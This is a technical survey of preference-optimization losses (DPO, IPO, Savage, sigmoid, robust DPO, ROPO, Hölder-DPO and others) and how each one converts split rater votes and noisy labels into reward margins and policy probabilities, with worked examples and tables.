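In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) designed identity preference optimization (IPO) to have this effect because they were worried about unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers reply A to reply B, the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly only when A's score is infinitely far above B's. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the same infinite optimum for DPO's loss. The optimal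 language model then gives B zero probability, however much weight the developer put on staying close to the reference model.

Unanimity is common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer A and three raters judge the pair, all three choose A 51% of the time. Azar and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits and gives finite scores. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. A saturating loss makes the problem worse. For one such loss, An and colleagues show that the best margin is infinite for any vote that isn't tied, unless the developer penalises large margins.

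IPO instead trains ρ towards a finite target for each comparison, 1/(2τ), where τ is the weight on staying close to the reference model. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5, so even unanimous raters can shift the odds between two replies by a factor of only about 148. The notation for this parabola varies. *PORT* (2026) puts the target at 1/2, and Tang and colleagues rescale the margin so that the target is 1.

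This restraint can keep the model from adopting the raters' ranking. Suppose the reference model gave the rejected reply 1,000 times the probability of the chosen one. After IPO has hit its target exactly, the trained model still gives the rejected reply nearly 7 times the probability of the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) states that, in general, IPO ranks every pair as the raters did only if the target is large enough to overcome the reference model's bias on every pair. The right tail of squared loss can therefore preserve the reference model's ranking even when the raters unanimously prefer the other reply.

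Penalising large positive margins can also protect a minority. Once the majority's margin on a contested pair passes the target, the majority's own comparisons start to pull in the dissenters' direction. Robustness is another reason for the penalty. Masnadi-Shirazi (2010) argues in *On the Design of Robust Classifiers for Computer Vision* that a loss must penalise large positive margins as well as large negative ones to withstand noisy data.

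### How the right tail regularises

In 2024, Tang and colleagues generalised these observations to explain how preference losses keep a model near its reference. Any smooth loss is approximately a parabola near a margin of zero, and the ratio of its curvature to its slope there gives the strength of regularisation. The ratio is 1 for squared loss and 1/2 for logistic loss. At larger positive margins, the effect depends on the loss's right tail. A loss that keeps sloping downwards keeps raising the winning reply's probability, though ever more slowly, while one that flattens completely or turns upwards stops the rise. In their example with three replies, one of which always beat the other two, DPO kept raising that reply's probability, whereas squared loss limited it.

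Their language-model experiments, on a summarisation task, mostly agreed. At high β, squared loss and a version of it that is flat beyond the target kept the model closest to the reference. Hinge loss allowed more drift, and the logistic, exponential and Savage losses allowed the most. The exponential loss is informative because it has the same curvature-to-slope ratio at zero as squared loss, but it let the model drift as the logistic loss did, whose right tail it shares.

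A preference loss regularises the model less directly than the divergence penalty in RLHF does. It restrains the model only on the replies in the dataset, while the penalty covers the replies that the model itself writes. Tang and colleagues found that the two measures moved together while the model stayed near the reference model, but not when it moved far away.

With β tuned, the losses produced models of similar quality. This is good evidence that the choice of loss affects average quality less than one might expect. But it reveals little about whose preferences the models learned, because a single 11-billion-parameter preference model represented every rater in the main experiment, so two models that pleased different minorities could have scored the same.

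Tang and colleagues also mistakenly list the Savage loss among the convex losses. Between any two of its points, a convex function never rises above the straight line joining them. The Savage loss is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and almost exactly 1 at −10, so if it were convex it could be at most 0.62 at −5, but it is 0.99 there. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos say that their loss is not convex, and that they gave up convexity so that it would level off for outliers. The loss is convex to the right of −0.69, so what Tang and colleagues conclude about its right tail still holds. In the left tail, however, the lack of convexity can leave training with more than one solution.

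### Ten raters and one parameter

Suppose a reward model is fully trained except for one parameter, θ, the number of points it adds to a blunt reply's score. The remaining data are ten raters' choices between a blunt reply and a cautious one. Seven raters see a pair in which the blunt reply scores four points lower before θ is added, and they choose it anyway. The other three see a pair in which the cautious reply scores four points lower before θ is added, and they choose the cautious reply. The margin, which is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's, is θ − 4 for the seven and −θ − 4 for the three. The model therefore agrees with the seven only if θ is above 4, and with the three only if θ is below −4.

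Under squared loss, the pulls balance when 7 × 2(5 − θ) = 3 × 2(5 + θ), which gives θ = 2. The other balance points need a computer or a longer calculation by hand.

| Loss | Balance point θ | Margin of the seven | Margin of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| Logistic | 4.29 | 0.29 | −8.29 |
| Cauchy link, starting at 0 | 6.84 | 2.84 | −10.84 |
| Cauchy link, starting at −3 | −4.83 | −8.83 | 0.83 |

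Squared loss produces a compromise that gets all ten choices wrong. Each of the three minority choices pulls with a force of 14 and each of the seven majority choices with a force of 6, so the model settles well short of the majority's preference and doesn't match the minority's either.

Logistic loss narrowly favors the seven. The three each pull at nearly the maximum of 1, and the seven match that combined pull of nearly 3 at a margin slightly above zero. Adding a fourth rater to the cautious side reverses the result, with θ settling at 3.71 and the model getting all eleven choices wrong. Near a tie, a firmly contradicted rater pulls twice as hard as an undecided one, so under these conditions a minority can block a majority almost twice its size.

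The Cauchy link has two solutions, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. From θ = 0, where the model contradicts all ten raters equally, training reaches the solution that favours the seven. As θ rises, the three become more extreme and their pull weakens, so the model ends up further from them than it does under logistic loss. If training starts at θ = −3, with a model that already leans towards caution, the seven are at a margin of −7 and pull with a combined force of 0.99, while the three are at −1 and pull with a force of 1.91. The model moves further towards caution, and the majority end up as the outliers. The total loss at that solution is 24.3, against 11.4 at the other, but training gets stuck there, as the search under Tukey's loss did. Training reaches the minority's solution when it starts below θ = −1.77. Under the Savage loss the threshold is −0.45, so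 an even milder initial lean towards caution is enough.

Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos argue that what matters is the shape of the lowest expected loss reachable at each vote share, not the convexity of the loss. Their argument works when each pair can have its own score difference. On a single pair split seven to three, for example, the Savage loss has one balance point, the same as the logistic loss. Here, two pairs share a parameter, as thousands of pairs do in any real reward model, and the guarantee no longer applies. *Fisher Consistent Loss Functions and Applications* acknowledges that the global minimum of a non-convex loss remains difficult to find. It offers an algorithm that reaches local minima and argues that these can still yield the best classification rule. In the ten-rater example, though, one local minimum matches the preference of the seven raters and the other matches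 that of the three.

The starting point therefore helps decide whose preferences count. DPO usually begins at the reference model, where every margin is zero and, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* notes, every pair has the same weight. Other things being equal, the larger group then determines which way training first moves. When a reward model continues from an earlier one, pairs start with different weights because the earlier data have already spread the margins out. Under the Cauchy link, starting at θ = −3, it would take fourteen raters on the blunt side to outweigh the three on the cautious side.

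## How a loss turns a split vote into a score

The ten raters of the last example were tied together by one parameter, so a choice about one pair also moved the scores on the other. The loss is easier to see at work on a single pair whose score difference can take any value without affecting anything else. Let d again be the score of the blunt reply to the café question minus the score of the cautious one, and let p be the vote share, the fraction of raters who prefer the blunt reply. The average loss is p × f(d) + (1 − p) × f(−d), and at its lowest point the two sides pull equally hard:

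p × pull(d) = (1 − p) × pull(−d)

Under logistic loss, each rater who chose the blunt reply pulls with a force of 1 − σ(d), and each rater who chose the cautious one pulls with a force of σ(d). The two sides balance when p(1 − σ(d)) = (1 − p)σ(d), which simplifies to σ(d) = p, or d = log(p/(1 − p)). For the café vote, p = 0.7 and d ≈ 0.85. The 70 raters then pull with a force of 0.3 each and the 30 with a force of 0.7 each, so each side pulls with a total force of 21.

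The same equation gives the best margins for the other losses. For exponential loss, p × exp(−d) = (1 − p) × exp(d), so d is half the logistic value. For squared loss, p(1 − d) = (1 − p)(1 + d), so d = 2p − 1. Under hinge loss, every rater pulls with a force of 1 while d is between −1 and 1, so the larger side moves d to 1, where its pull stops. Under sigmoid loss, a rater's pull is equally strong at d and −d, so the larger side has the stronger total pull at every margin and d grows without limit.

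| Loss | Best margin for a majority p | 70/30 | 90/10 | Can p be read back? | Pull of a badly contradicted rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | ½ log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.42 | 1.10 | yes | grows without limit |
| Squared (IPO) | 2p − 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | yes | grows without limit |
| Probit | Φ⁻¹(p) | 0.52 | 1.28 | yes | grows without limit |
| Logistic (DPO) | log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.85 | 2.20 | yes | levels off |
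| Cauchy link | tan(π(p − ½)) | 0.73 | 3.08 | yes | fades to zero |
| Savage | log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.85 | 2.20 | yes | fades to zero |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | constant |
| Sigmoid | none | no limit | no limit | no | fades to zero |

All eight losses favour the reply that most raters chose. Tang and colleagues note that this holds for any smooth convex loss that slopes downwards at zero. The losses differ in how far ahead they put that reply, and in whether its lead depends on the size of the majority. With hinge loss, a 51% majority produces the same lead as a 99% majority.

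### Keeping the share and limiting the pull

A loss is share-preserving if its best fit on a single pair reproduces the vote share as a probability. That probability is σ(d) for logistic loss, σ(2d) for exponential loss, and (1 + d)/2 for squared loss. Statisticians call such losses proper. *DPO Unchained* (2025) defines a loss as proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. DPO's log loss is strictly proper. It preserves the recorded share, so mistaken votes and paid votes count in full.

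A loss can nearly ignore badly contradicted raters without erasing minorities. The Savage loss, for example, never exceeds 1, and its pull fades to zero for those raters, yet it turns a 70/30 vote into a 70/30 prediction. Let q = σ(d) be the probability the model gives to the blunt reply. The loss is (1 − q)² for each rater who chose the blunt reply and q² for each who chose the cautious one, which is the Brier score, a standard way of grading probability forecasts. If a fraction p of raters chose the blunt reply, the average loss is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest at q = p.

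The sigmoid loss has the same two robust features, but it is 1 − q for a vote in favor and q for a vote against, without the squares. Its average, p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, is a straight line in q, so its minimum is at q = 0 or q = 1. Minimizing it turns both a 70/30 vote and a 51/49 vote into a certainty.

Squared loss is a Brier score too. If a margin of d stands for a probability of (1 + d)/2, then (1 − d)² is four times the squared forecasting error. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos built the Savage loss by keeping squared loss's lowest expected loss at each vote share, up to a constant factor, and changing only the curve that turns margins into probabilities. Both losses preserve the share, but the pull of squared loss grows without limit while that of the Savage loss dies away.

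In the balance equation, the best margin depends only on the ratio between the two sides' pulls, but a rater's influence on the rest of the model depends on the size of their pull. At a score difference of 5, a contradicted rater pulls 148 times as hard as a satisfied one under both logistic and Savage loss. Compared with an undecided rater, however, the contradicted rater pulls twice as hard under logistic loss and hardly at all under Savage. The two losses therefore treat the minority identically within a single pair, but when pairs share parameters, a minority that the model already contradicts strongly has far less influence under Savage. This is why the ten-rater example could have two different outcomes.

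### From a score to a reply

Users see replies, and the step from scores to replies can erase a minority that the loss preserved. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the one DPO starts from, the odds between the two replies are

odds under the reference model × exp(d/β)

Tang and colleagues prove that training directly on log-ratios has the same optimum as first fitting rewards with the same loss, so the formula also covers DPO and related methods. With logistic loss, exp(d/β) equals (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power 1/β. If the reference model finds the two replies equally likely, a 70/30 vote gives a 70/30 policy when β is 1. When β is 0.1, the policy's odds are 7/3 to the tenth power, about 4,800 to 1.

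The table gives the odds in favour of the majority's reply, again for a neutral reference model.

| Loss | 70/30, β = 1 | 90/10, β = 1 | 70/30, β = 0.1 | 90/10, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or Savage | 2.3 | 9 | 4,800 | 3.5 billion |
| Exponential | 1.5 | 3 | 69 | 59,000 |
| Squared | 1.5 | 2.2 | 55 | 3,000 |
| Hinge | 2.7 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 22,000 |

With β at 1, exponential and squared loss give the 30% minority about 40% of the replies, more than its share. With β at 0.1, every loss in the table gives it less than 2%. Changing the loss is partly equivalent to changing β. On a free pair, exponential loss with β at 0.5 gives exactly the same policy as logistic loss with β at 1, so a developer who compares two losses at the same β is comparing two strengths of regularisation.

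Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. They calculate that at β = 0.1, a reply that 80% of raters prefer gets 99.9999% of the probability. A 51/49 vote gives probabilities of about 60/40 at β = 0.1, but 98/2 at β = 0.01.

Raising β to 1 doesn't reliably make the policy match the vote, because the reference model's probabilities can outweigh it. If the reference model favors the cautious reply by nine to one, the 70 votes for the blunt reply raise its probability only to 21%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the policy matches the reward model's shares at β = 1 only if the reference model gives the two replies equal probability. The paper also tests whether real reference models do this, using two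 replies per prompt drawn from versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models' share for one reply over the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' shares were much more spread out. A likely reason is that the two replies often differ in length, which can change a reply's probability by an enormous factor.

Removing the reference model from the objective doesn't work either. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the divergence penalty with a plain reward for varied output, OPT-1.3B's perplexity rose from about 7 to over 2,300. Perplexity measures how improbable a model's text is token by token, so the rise suggests the model was writing mostly nonsense. A version that kept the reference penalty for implausible replies was usable. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model by 29%, from 2.23 to 1.57, but most of the mismatch remained.

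Slocum and colleagues attribute the problem to the divergence penalty, which uses one weight both to keep replies likely under the reference model and to keep them varied. Their method adds a separate weight, α, for variety. The optimal odds are then the reference odds to the power β/α times the vote odds to the power 1/α. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reference model's nine-to-one odds barely matter, and the blunt reply gets a probability of 65%.

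Quality fell as variety rose, so in practice they preferred a setting between the standard one and the proportional shares of α = 1. On grade-school maths problems, standard DPO did best on the easy and medium questions, while varied replies helped on the hardest ones, with a gain of 10% when the model had 128 attempts. They suspect that noisy data explains part of the loss in quality. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, and if much of that disagreement is random error, a low β filters it out as a majority vote would.

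Rater error is a serious argument for sharpening. If nine raters in ten pick the correct sum and one misreads the question, a policy that reproduces the vote shares gives a wrong sum one time in ten. Sharpening can also be right when raters sincerely disagree. If 30% of them prefer a cautious reply, a 70/30 policy gives that reply to three users in ten at random, whether or not they want caution. But the formula applies the same exponent to arithmetic mistakes as to disagreements about how to talk to someone risking their savings.

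All these odds describe the end point of training, but developers usually stop before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the distortion, though it does not change the target.

### What trained models do with a split

Many developers remove the split before they compute the loss. They collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, so a 70/30 pair enters training as 100/0, and even a share-preserving loss then reproduces a share of 100% instead of 70%.

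In a 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether keeping every vote helps by training Llama-3-8B reward models with logistic loss, once on majority labels and once on each rater's label separately. On 500 new pairs from a dataset with four raters per pair, keeping all the votes lowered the average probability the model gave to its favoured reply from 0.76 to 0.65. But it did not make the model better at identifying the pairs that had strongly divided the raters. The researchers ranked the pairs by how close the model's scores for the two replies were and measured how well this ranking identified those pairs, with 0.5 being chance. The model trained on majority labels got 0.458 and the one trained on all votes got 0.438. Two larger public reward models got 0.494 and 0.400.

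The derivation for a free pair is consistent with this result, because it covers a pair whose votes the model can fit without constraint. For a new pair, the model has to predict from the text that people will disagree. That seems difficult but not hopeless, since a model that predicted a spread of opinion for each reply, as well as an average, reached 0.615 on the same test.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a further limit of a single score: a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin. Two replies that everyone finds interchangeable get a margin of zero, and so do two replies that divide people into equal, passionate camps. Predicting a spread for each reply could distinguish these cases, but votes alone can't determine the size of the spread. A score gap of 0.52 with a combined spread of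 1 predicts a 70/30 vote, and so does a gap of 5.2 with a combined spread of 10. Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per reply, recording whether its quality passes a low bar and a high bar, are enough to determine both the score and the spread. Their method beat the alternatives on four datasets with split votes. However, the extra labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the estimate of how much people disagree depends partly on the judgments of models.

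Language models that act as judges often return only a verdict, which worsens their expected score when people disagree. For a 70/30 pair, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while a flat verdict for the majority has a worse score of 0.30. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that under any strictly proper score, reporting the vote share is better than any all-or-nothing verdict wherever people are split. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) derives the same difference, 0.09, as a lower bound on the squared error of a single reward model on such a pair, assuming that the model simply picks its higher-scoring reply. Small ensembles of weaker models got below that bound on four datasets. A single reward model whose scores pass through σ can in principle match the share exactly.

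Recent judges still tend to pick a side rather than reflect how people split. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) asked people and models to compare charts and sampled each model ten times. Even a perfect predictor would look somewhat wrong with ten samples, so the study simulated such a predictor as a baseline. As a group, the frontier models were about four times as far from the human panel as that baseline, and they tended to give the same verdict every time on pairs that divided people. Only Phi-4 was as well calibrated as the simulated predictor. The study's 24 pairs are too few to rank individual models, but the gap for the group is large.

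*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' scores with human ratings. The scores of one 70-billion-parameter reward model had a correlation of 0.25 with people's ratings over 500 examples, and 0.11 over the 65% on which people disagreed most. Some of this drop would happen with any model, because average ratings are less reliable where raters disagree.

### Majority labels for hate speech

The most direct recent test of majority labels is a content moderation study, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026). It used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. On 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

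The researchers trained three classifiers from BERT, a small language model. They trained the first on majority labels and the second on the vote shares, with a share-preserving loss. The third had a separate output for each of 106 crowdworkers and averaged those outputs to make a prediction.

| Training | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong on hate/offensive splits |
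|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Vote shares | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| One output per rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change to the training objective can recover what majority voting discards, and that the problem has to be fixed when people label the data. The accuracy gap of 22 to 28 points is weak support for this, because disputed posts would be harder to classify under any training method. If the public is evenly divided on a post, the majority vote among three raters is random, and no classifier can predict it better than chance.

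The confidence figures are better evidence. Looking only at errors makes all three models seem overconfident, but the model trained on majority labels was the most confident when wrong. Training on vote shares instead lowered that confidence without noticeably reducing accuracy. The third model's lower figure is harder to interpret, because averaging 106 outputs flattens a prediction whenever the outputs differ. As the researchers acknowledge, averaging also merges the raters again at the last step, so the experiment doesn't show what separate outputs could do for a minority.

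HateXplain also records which words each crowdworker highlighted as the reason for a label. On posts where raters split between hate and offensive, the highlights of pairs who chose different labels overlapped about as much as those of pairs who chose the same one (0.586 against 0.568, where 1 means identical). This suggests that raters responded to the same words but disagreed about when offensive language becomes hate speech. With only three raters per post, though, a two-to-one vote could reflect anything from an even split in the population to a single careless click. The study also covers only one dataset and one small model, and it tests labels for posts, not comparisons between replies.

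## Losses built to tolerate wrong labels

A careless click and a sincere objection leave the same record, so anyone who wants to correct for the clicks has to assume something about how they arise. The usual assumption is random flipping. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, let every rater choose sincerely and then reverse the recorded choice with a probability ε below one half. This flip rate is the same for every pair, whatever the two replies say. If a share p of raters truly prefer the first reply, the dataset records a share of

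v = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Flips therefore push every vote towards an even split. When ε is 0.1, a true split of 75/25 is recorded as 70/30, so DPO, which fits the recorded share, is off by five points. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the error for any pair as 2ε × |p − ½|, which is zero when raters split evenly and largest when they are unanimous.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

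In 2023 Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO, which applies label smoothing, a technique from classification, to comparisons. Each recorded choice counts as 1 − ε of a vote for the chosen reply and ε of a vote for the rejected one. If f(m) is DPO's loss, −log σ(m), the new loss is

(1 − ε)f(m) + εf(−m)

Conservative DPO's pull is DPO's pull minus ε. With ε at 0.1, the pull reverses once the model gives the rater's choice more than 90% probability, so even unanimous votes produce a finite score difference, much as they do under IPO. This helps against overconfidence but doesn't correct for flipped labels. Conservative DPO in effect adds the noise a second time, so on a recorded 70/30 vote its best fit is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%, which is further from the true 75% than plain DPO's 70%.

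Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, robust DPO, subtracts the second term and rescales:

[(1 − ε)f(m) − εf(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

With this formula, the flips cancel out on average. If a rater's true choice has margin m, the dataset records it correctly with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε, and averaging the formula over those two cases gives exactly f(m). For the recorded 70/30 vote with ε = 0.1, the best fit is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 75%, which leaves the sincere minority its true share of 25%.

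Robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the pull that every comparison has under DPO, including those the model already fits, where ε is the share of wrong labels. It therefore doesn't limit anyone's pull. Its guarantee is that estimates become accurate with enough data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that for a log-linear model with d parameters, n comparisons and a reference model that covers the features well, the estimation error is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε). If 40% of labels are wrong, matching the precision of clean data therefore takes about 25 times as many comparisons.

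The proof also assumes that ε is known, but in practice Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. A wrong value can distort sincere votes. Suppose nobody misclicked on the café question, but the developer sets ε to 0.2. Robust DPO then turns the 70/30 vote into 83/17. At 0.3 it turns the vote into 100/0, erasing the 30 sincere votes for caution. At higher settings there is no best fit, because the loss keeps falling without limit as the score difference grows. The same happens at any setting on a pair with only one vote.

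A more direct approach is to maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices under the flip model, which gives the loss

−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]

Chowdhury and colleagues set this loss aside because it is a biased estimate of DPO's loss. Its best fit on a single pair is still 75%, the same as robust DPO's, but its left tail is completely different. The next table uses ε = 0.1.

| Loss | Best fit to a recorded 70/30 vote | Pull at −5 | At 0 | At 5 |
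|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Conservative DPO | 66% | 0.89 | 0.40 | −0.093 |
| Robust DPO | 75% | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.132 |
| Flip likelihood | 75% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.006 |

Under the flip likelihood, a choice to which the model assigns very low probability is most likely a mistake, so it has little effect on training. The loss never exceeds −log ε, which is 2.3 here. Like the Savage loss, it preserves minority preferences on a single pair but nearly ignores the raters whose choices the model gives the lowest probability.

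### Certainty in the majority's choice

Symmetric losses do without the flip rate. A loss is symmetric if f(m) + f(−m) equals the same constant K at every margin, as it does for the sigmoid loss, where K is 1. If R is a model's average loss on clean data, flips change it to

(1 − ε)R + ε(K − R) = (1 − 2ε)R + εK

As long as ε is below one half, this multiplies every model's loss by the same positive number and adds the same constant, so the model with the lowest loss on clean data still has the lowest loss on flipped data.

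Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, build a training method, SymPO, on this property. They extend the argument to one-sided errors, such as those of a rater who favours GPT-4 over GPT-3 regardless of quality. Their proof needs error rates below one half, so it would fail if every rater always did this, because every label would be wrong on the pairs where GPT-3 gave the better reply. The guarantee covers only the ranking of replies, but they prove that a correct ranking is enough for the trained model to earn a higher average reward than the reference model. They also assume that a reply has the higher true reward exactly when more than half of people prefer it, so a 51% majority and a 99% majority lead to the same ranking.

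Liang and colleagues state that when fewer than half of the labels are flipped, the best fit under the sigmoid loss gives probability 1 to the reply that most raters truly prefer. This follows from the straight-line argument for a free pair, because these flips make the line less steep but don't reverse its slope.

Whether certainty is right depends on where the minority votes came from. Suppose a hundred people compare two answers to a sum, and all of them know which is correct, but 30 click the wrong button. The record is 70/30, but the true preference is 100/0. The sigmoid loss recovers it exactly, while DPO would stay 30 points short. On the café question the record is also 70/30, but nobody misclicked, so DPO has the right share and the sigmoid loss, which again gives 100/0, is 30 points off. The theorem holds in both cases because it guarantees only that flips won't change the fit,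 and on the café question the fit was already wrong on clean data.

Liang and colleagues seem aware of the danger. ROPO's loss is a mixture,

[4α/(1 + α)²] × [−log σ(m) + α × σ(−m)]

and they give as one reason for keeping the DPO term that its softer probabilities could help avoid discrimination against minorities. At their main setting of α = 14, it doesn't soften much. The best fit to a 70/30 vote is 95%, and across the range they tried, from α = 6 to α = 30, it runs from 91% to 98%. The DPO term does keep the pull from dying out completely. A badly contradicted rater still pulls about a quarter as hard as an undecided one.

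Between rounds of training, ROPO also removes some comparisons entirely, by default the 20% with the highest losses. For the café pair, those would be the votes for caution. To keep the prompts in the data, the model writes new replies to them, and training then treats the original replies as better than the new ones. The rater's choice between the original replies is still lost.

ROPO works well with flipped labels. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's preferred summaries. ROPO won 79% of the time with no added flips and 76% with 40% of labels flipped, while DPO fell from 63% to 50%. They also tested ROPO's parts separately on a dialogue dataset. The loss alone lowered results by 1.4 points with no added flips and raised them by 3.7 with 40% flipped. They call the filtering the most effective part, but at 40%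 it added only another 1.7. A smaller α worked better for dialogue and a larger one for summaries, which they attribute to summarising being the more objective task. Their explanation fits the examples of the sum and the café question.

### Judging comparisons one at a time

Other methods try to work out which labels are wrong. R3M, which Bukharin and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives each comparison its own correction δ, added to the margin, and charges for using it:

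−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|

Solving for δ by hand gives zero as long as DPO's pull is below λ. Beyond that, δ absorbs just enough of the misfit to hold the pull at λ. Like Huber's loss, R3M therefore clips the pull but leaves every contradicted rater some influence. The café vote becomes 79/21 with λ at 0.5 and 87/13 with λ at 0.3.

The penalty on δ is meant for rare errors. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that R3M's theory requires the share of wrong labels to approach zero as the dataset grows. In practice, collecting more data doesn't reduce the error rate or the share of people who want a cautious answer.

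Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable the labels are during training. They have in mind mistakes, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or hostile raters. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. Given the current model and a reliability η, Bayes' rule yields the probability that a label is correct:

w = ησ(m) / [ησ(m) + (1 − η)(1 − σ(m))]

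Training then counts the comparison as w of a vote for the chosen reply and 1 − w for the other, and updates the reliability using the average of w. With η = 0.9, if the model gave the rater's choice a 10% chance, w is 0.5 and the comparison counts equally for both replies. If the model gave it a 1% chance, w is 0.08, so most of the rater's vote goes to the reply they rejected. For a fixed η, the pull is identical to that of the flip likelihood with ε = 1 − η.

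Learning η is difficult. A 70/30 vote on a single pair is equally consistent with perfectly reliable raters who disagree and with raters who share a preference but report it correctly only 70% of the time. Any estimate of reliability has to come from comparing raters' labels with the model's predictions on other pairs, so in practice raters count as reliable when they agree with the model.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also uses the flip likelihood, but predicts a separate flip rate for each pair from the replies' length, their perplexity and the model's margins. This seems more realistic, since people probably make more mistakes on long or confusing replies. If the predicted rate exceeds one half, training moves the model away from the reply the rater chose.

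They tested it by flipping labels according to such features. One of their datasets was Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred replies. With 40% of labels flipped, their method predicted 99% of held-out choices correctly, while DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and ROPO predicted between 57% and 62%. Protection against random flips evidently helps little when the errors follow a pattern. But sincere disagreement also follows patterns. If 40% of raters liked shorter replies, their choices would depend on length, as many of these simulated errors did, and a model that learned to predict "flips" from length could reverse those raters' choices.

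Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, address the opposite mistake, too much confidence in a weak majority. Their method, DPO-PRO, trains for the worst case over a range of plausible preference probabilities. They show that this amounts to DPO with a penalty on overconfidence where the preference signal is weak. In a simplified version, the true vote share could lie anywhere within r of the recorded one. The worst case for the model is that its favoured reply is less popular than recorded, which adds r × |d| to the loss. With r at 0.1, the best fit to the café's 70/30 vote is 60/40, whereas ROPO's loss pushes the 70% up to 95%. Any vote closer than 60/40 counts as a tie.

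Winsorized DPO (wDPO) appeared in March 2026. Statisticians winsorize data by replacing every value beyond some limit with the limit itself. In preference training, capping each comparison's pull on the model would act as R3M does, while capping the loss would remove the influence of the most contradicted raters. The revised paper, renamed *CompassDPO* (2026), has a different emphasis. It uses DPO's margin throughout training to keep unreliable comparisons from distorting each batch of updates.

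### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, require more than a bounded pull. They call a training objective robust only if it is redescending, meaning that a flipped comparison's influence on the fitted parameters falls to zero as the model's score for the wrongly rejected reply goes to infinity. They prove that DPO, IPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO all fail this test, as does Dr. DPO, which guards against a worst-case mix of the data. The sigmoid loss and the flip likelihood both have a vanishing pull, so the property is less rare than this list suggests.

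Their own method starts from the observation that DPO minimises a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data and the model. They replace it with a member of a more robust family, the Hölder divergences. After an approximation, training minimises the average of

−(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ + γσ(m)^(1+γ)

where γ is a setting above zero. The pull is γ(1 + γ) × σ(m)^γ × (1 − σ(m))². Its middle factor silences comparisons that the model contradicts. With γ = 2, the default, an undecided comparison pulls with a force of 0.375 and one at a margin of −5 with a force of 0.0003.

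The best fit on a free pair follows from setting the two sides' pulls equal. If q = σ(d) is the fitted probability of the majority's reply, then

p × q^γ × (1 − q)² = (1 − p) × (1 − q)^γ × q²

and dividing through gives

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(2 − γ)) for γ below 2

At γ = 1 the loss is the Savage loss minus a constant, and the exponent is 1, so the fit matches the vote share. As γ rises towards 2, the exponent grows without limit. A 70/30 vote becomes 84/16 at γ = 1.5 and 99/1 at γ = 1.8. At γ = 2, the default in Hölder-DPO, a majority rater and a minority rater pull equally hard at every score difference, so the fit favors the larger side with certainty, as it does with the sigmoid loss. The losses at m and −m then always add up to −1, which makes the default version a symmetric loss.

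When γ is above 2, the loss is still lowest when the model gives the majority's reply a 100% chance, but training may not reach that point. With γ = 4 and a 70/30 vote, a model that starts by giving the majority's reply less than a 40% chance ends up giving the minority's reply a 100% chance.

Robustness does not require any of this. The divergence behind the objective is smallest when the model matches the data, so for every γ its best fit on a single pair is the vote share. Computing it exactly requires summing the second term over both possible outcomes of a comparison. Fujisawa and colleagues instead average that term over the recorded choices, and they list the coarseness of this approximation as a limitation. The exact version would also be redescending.

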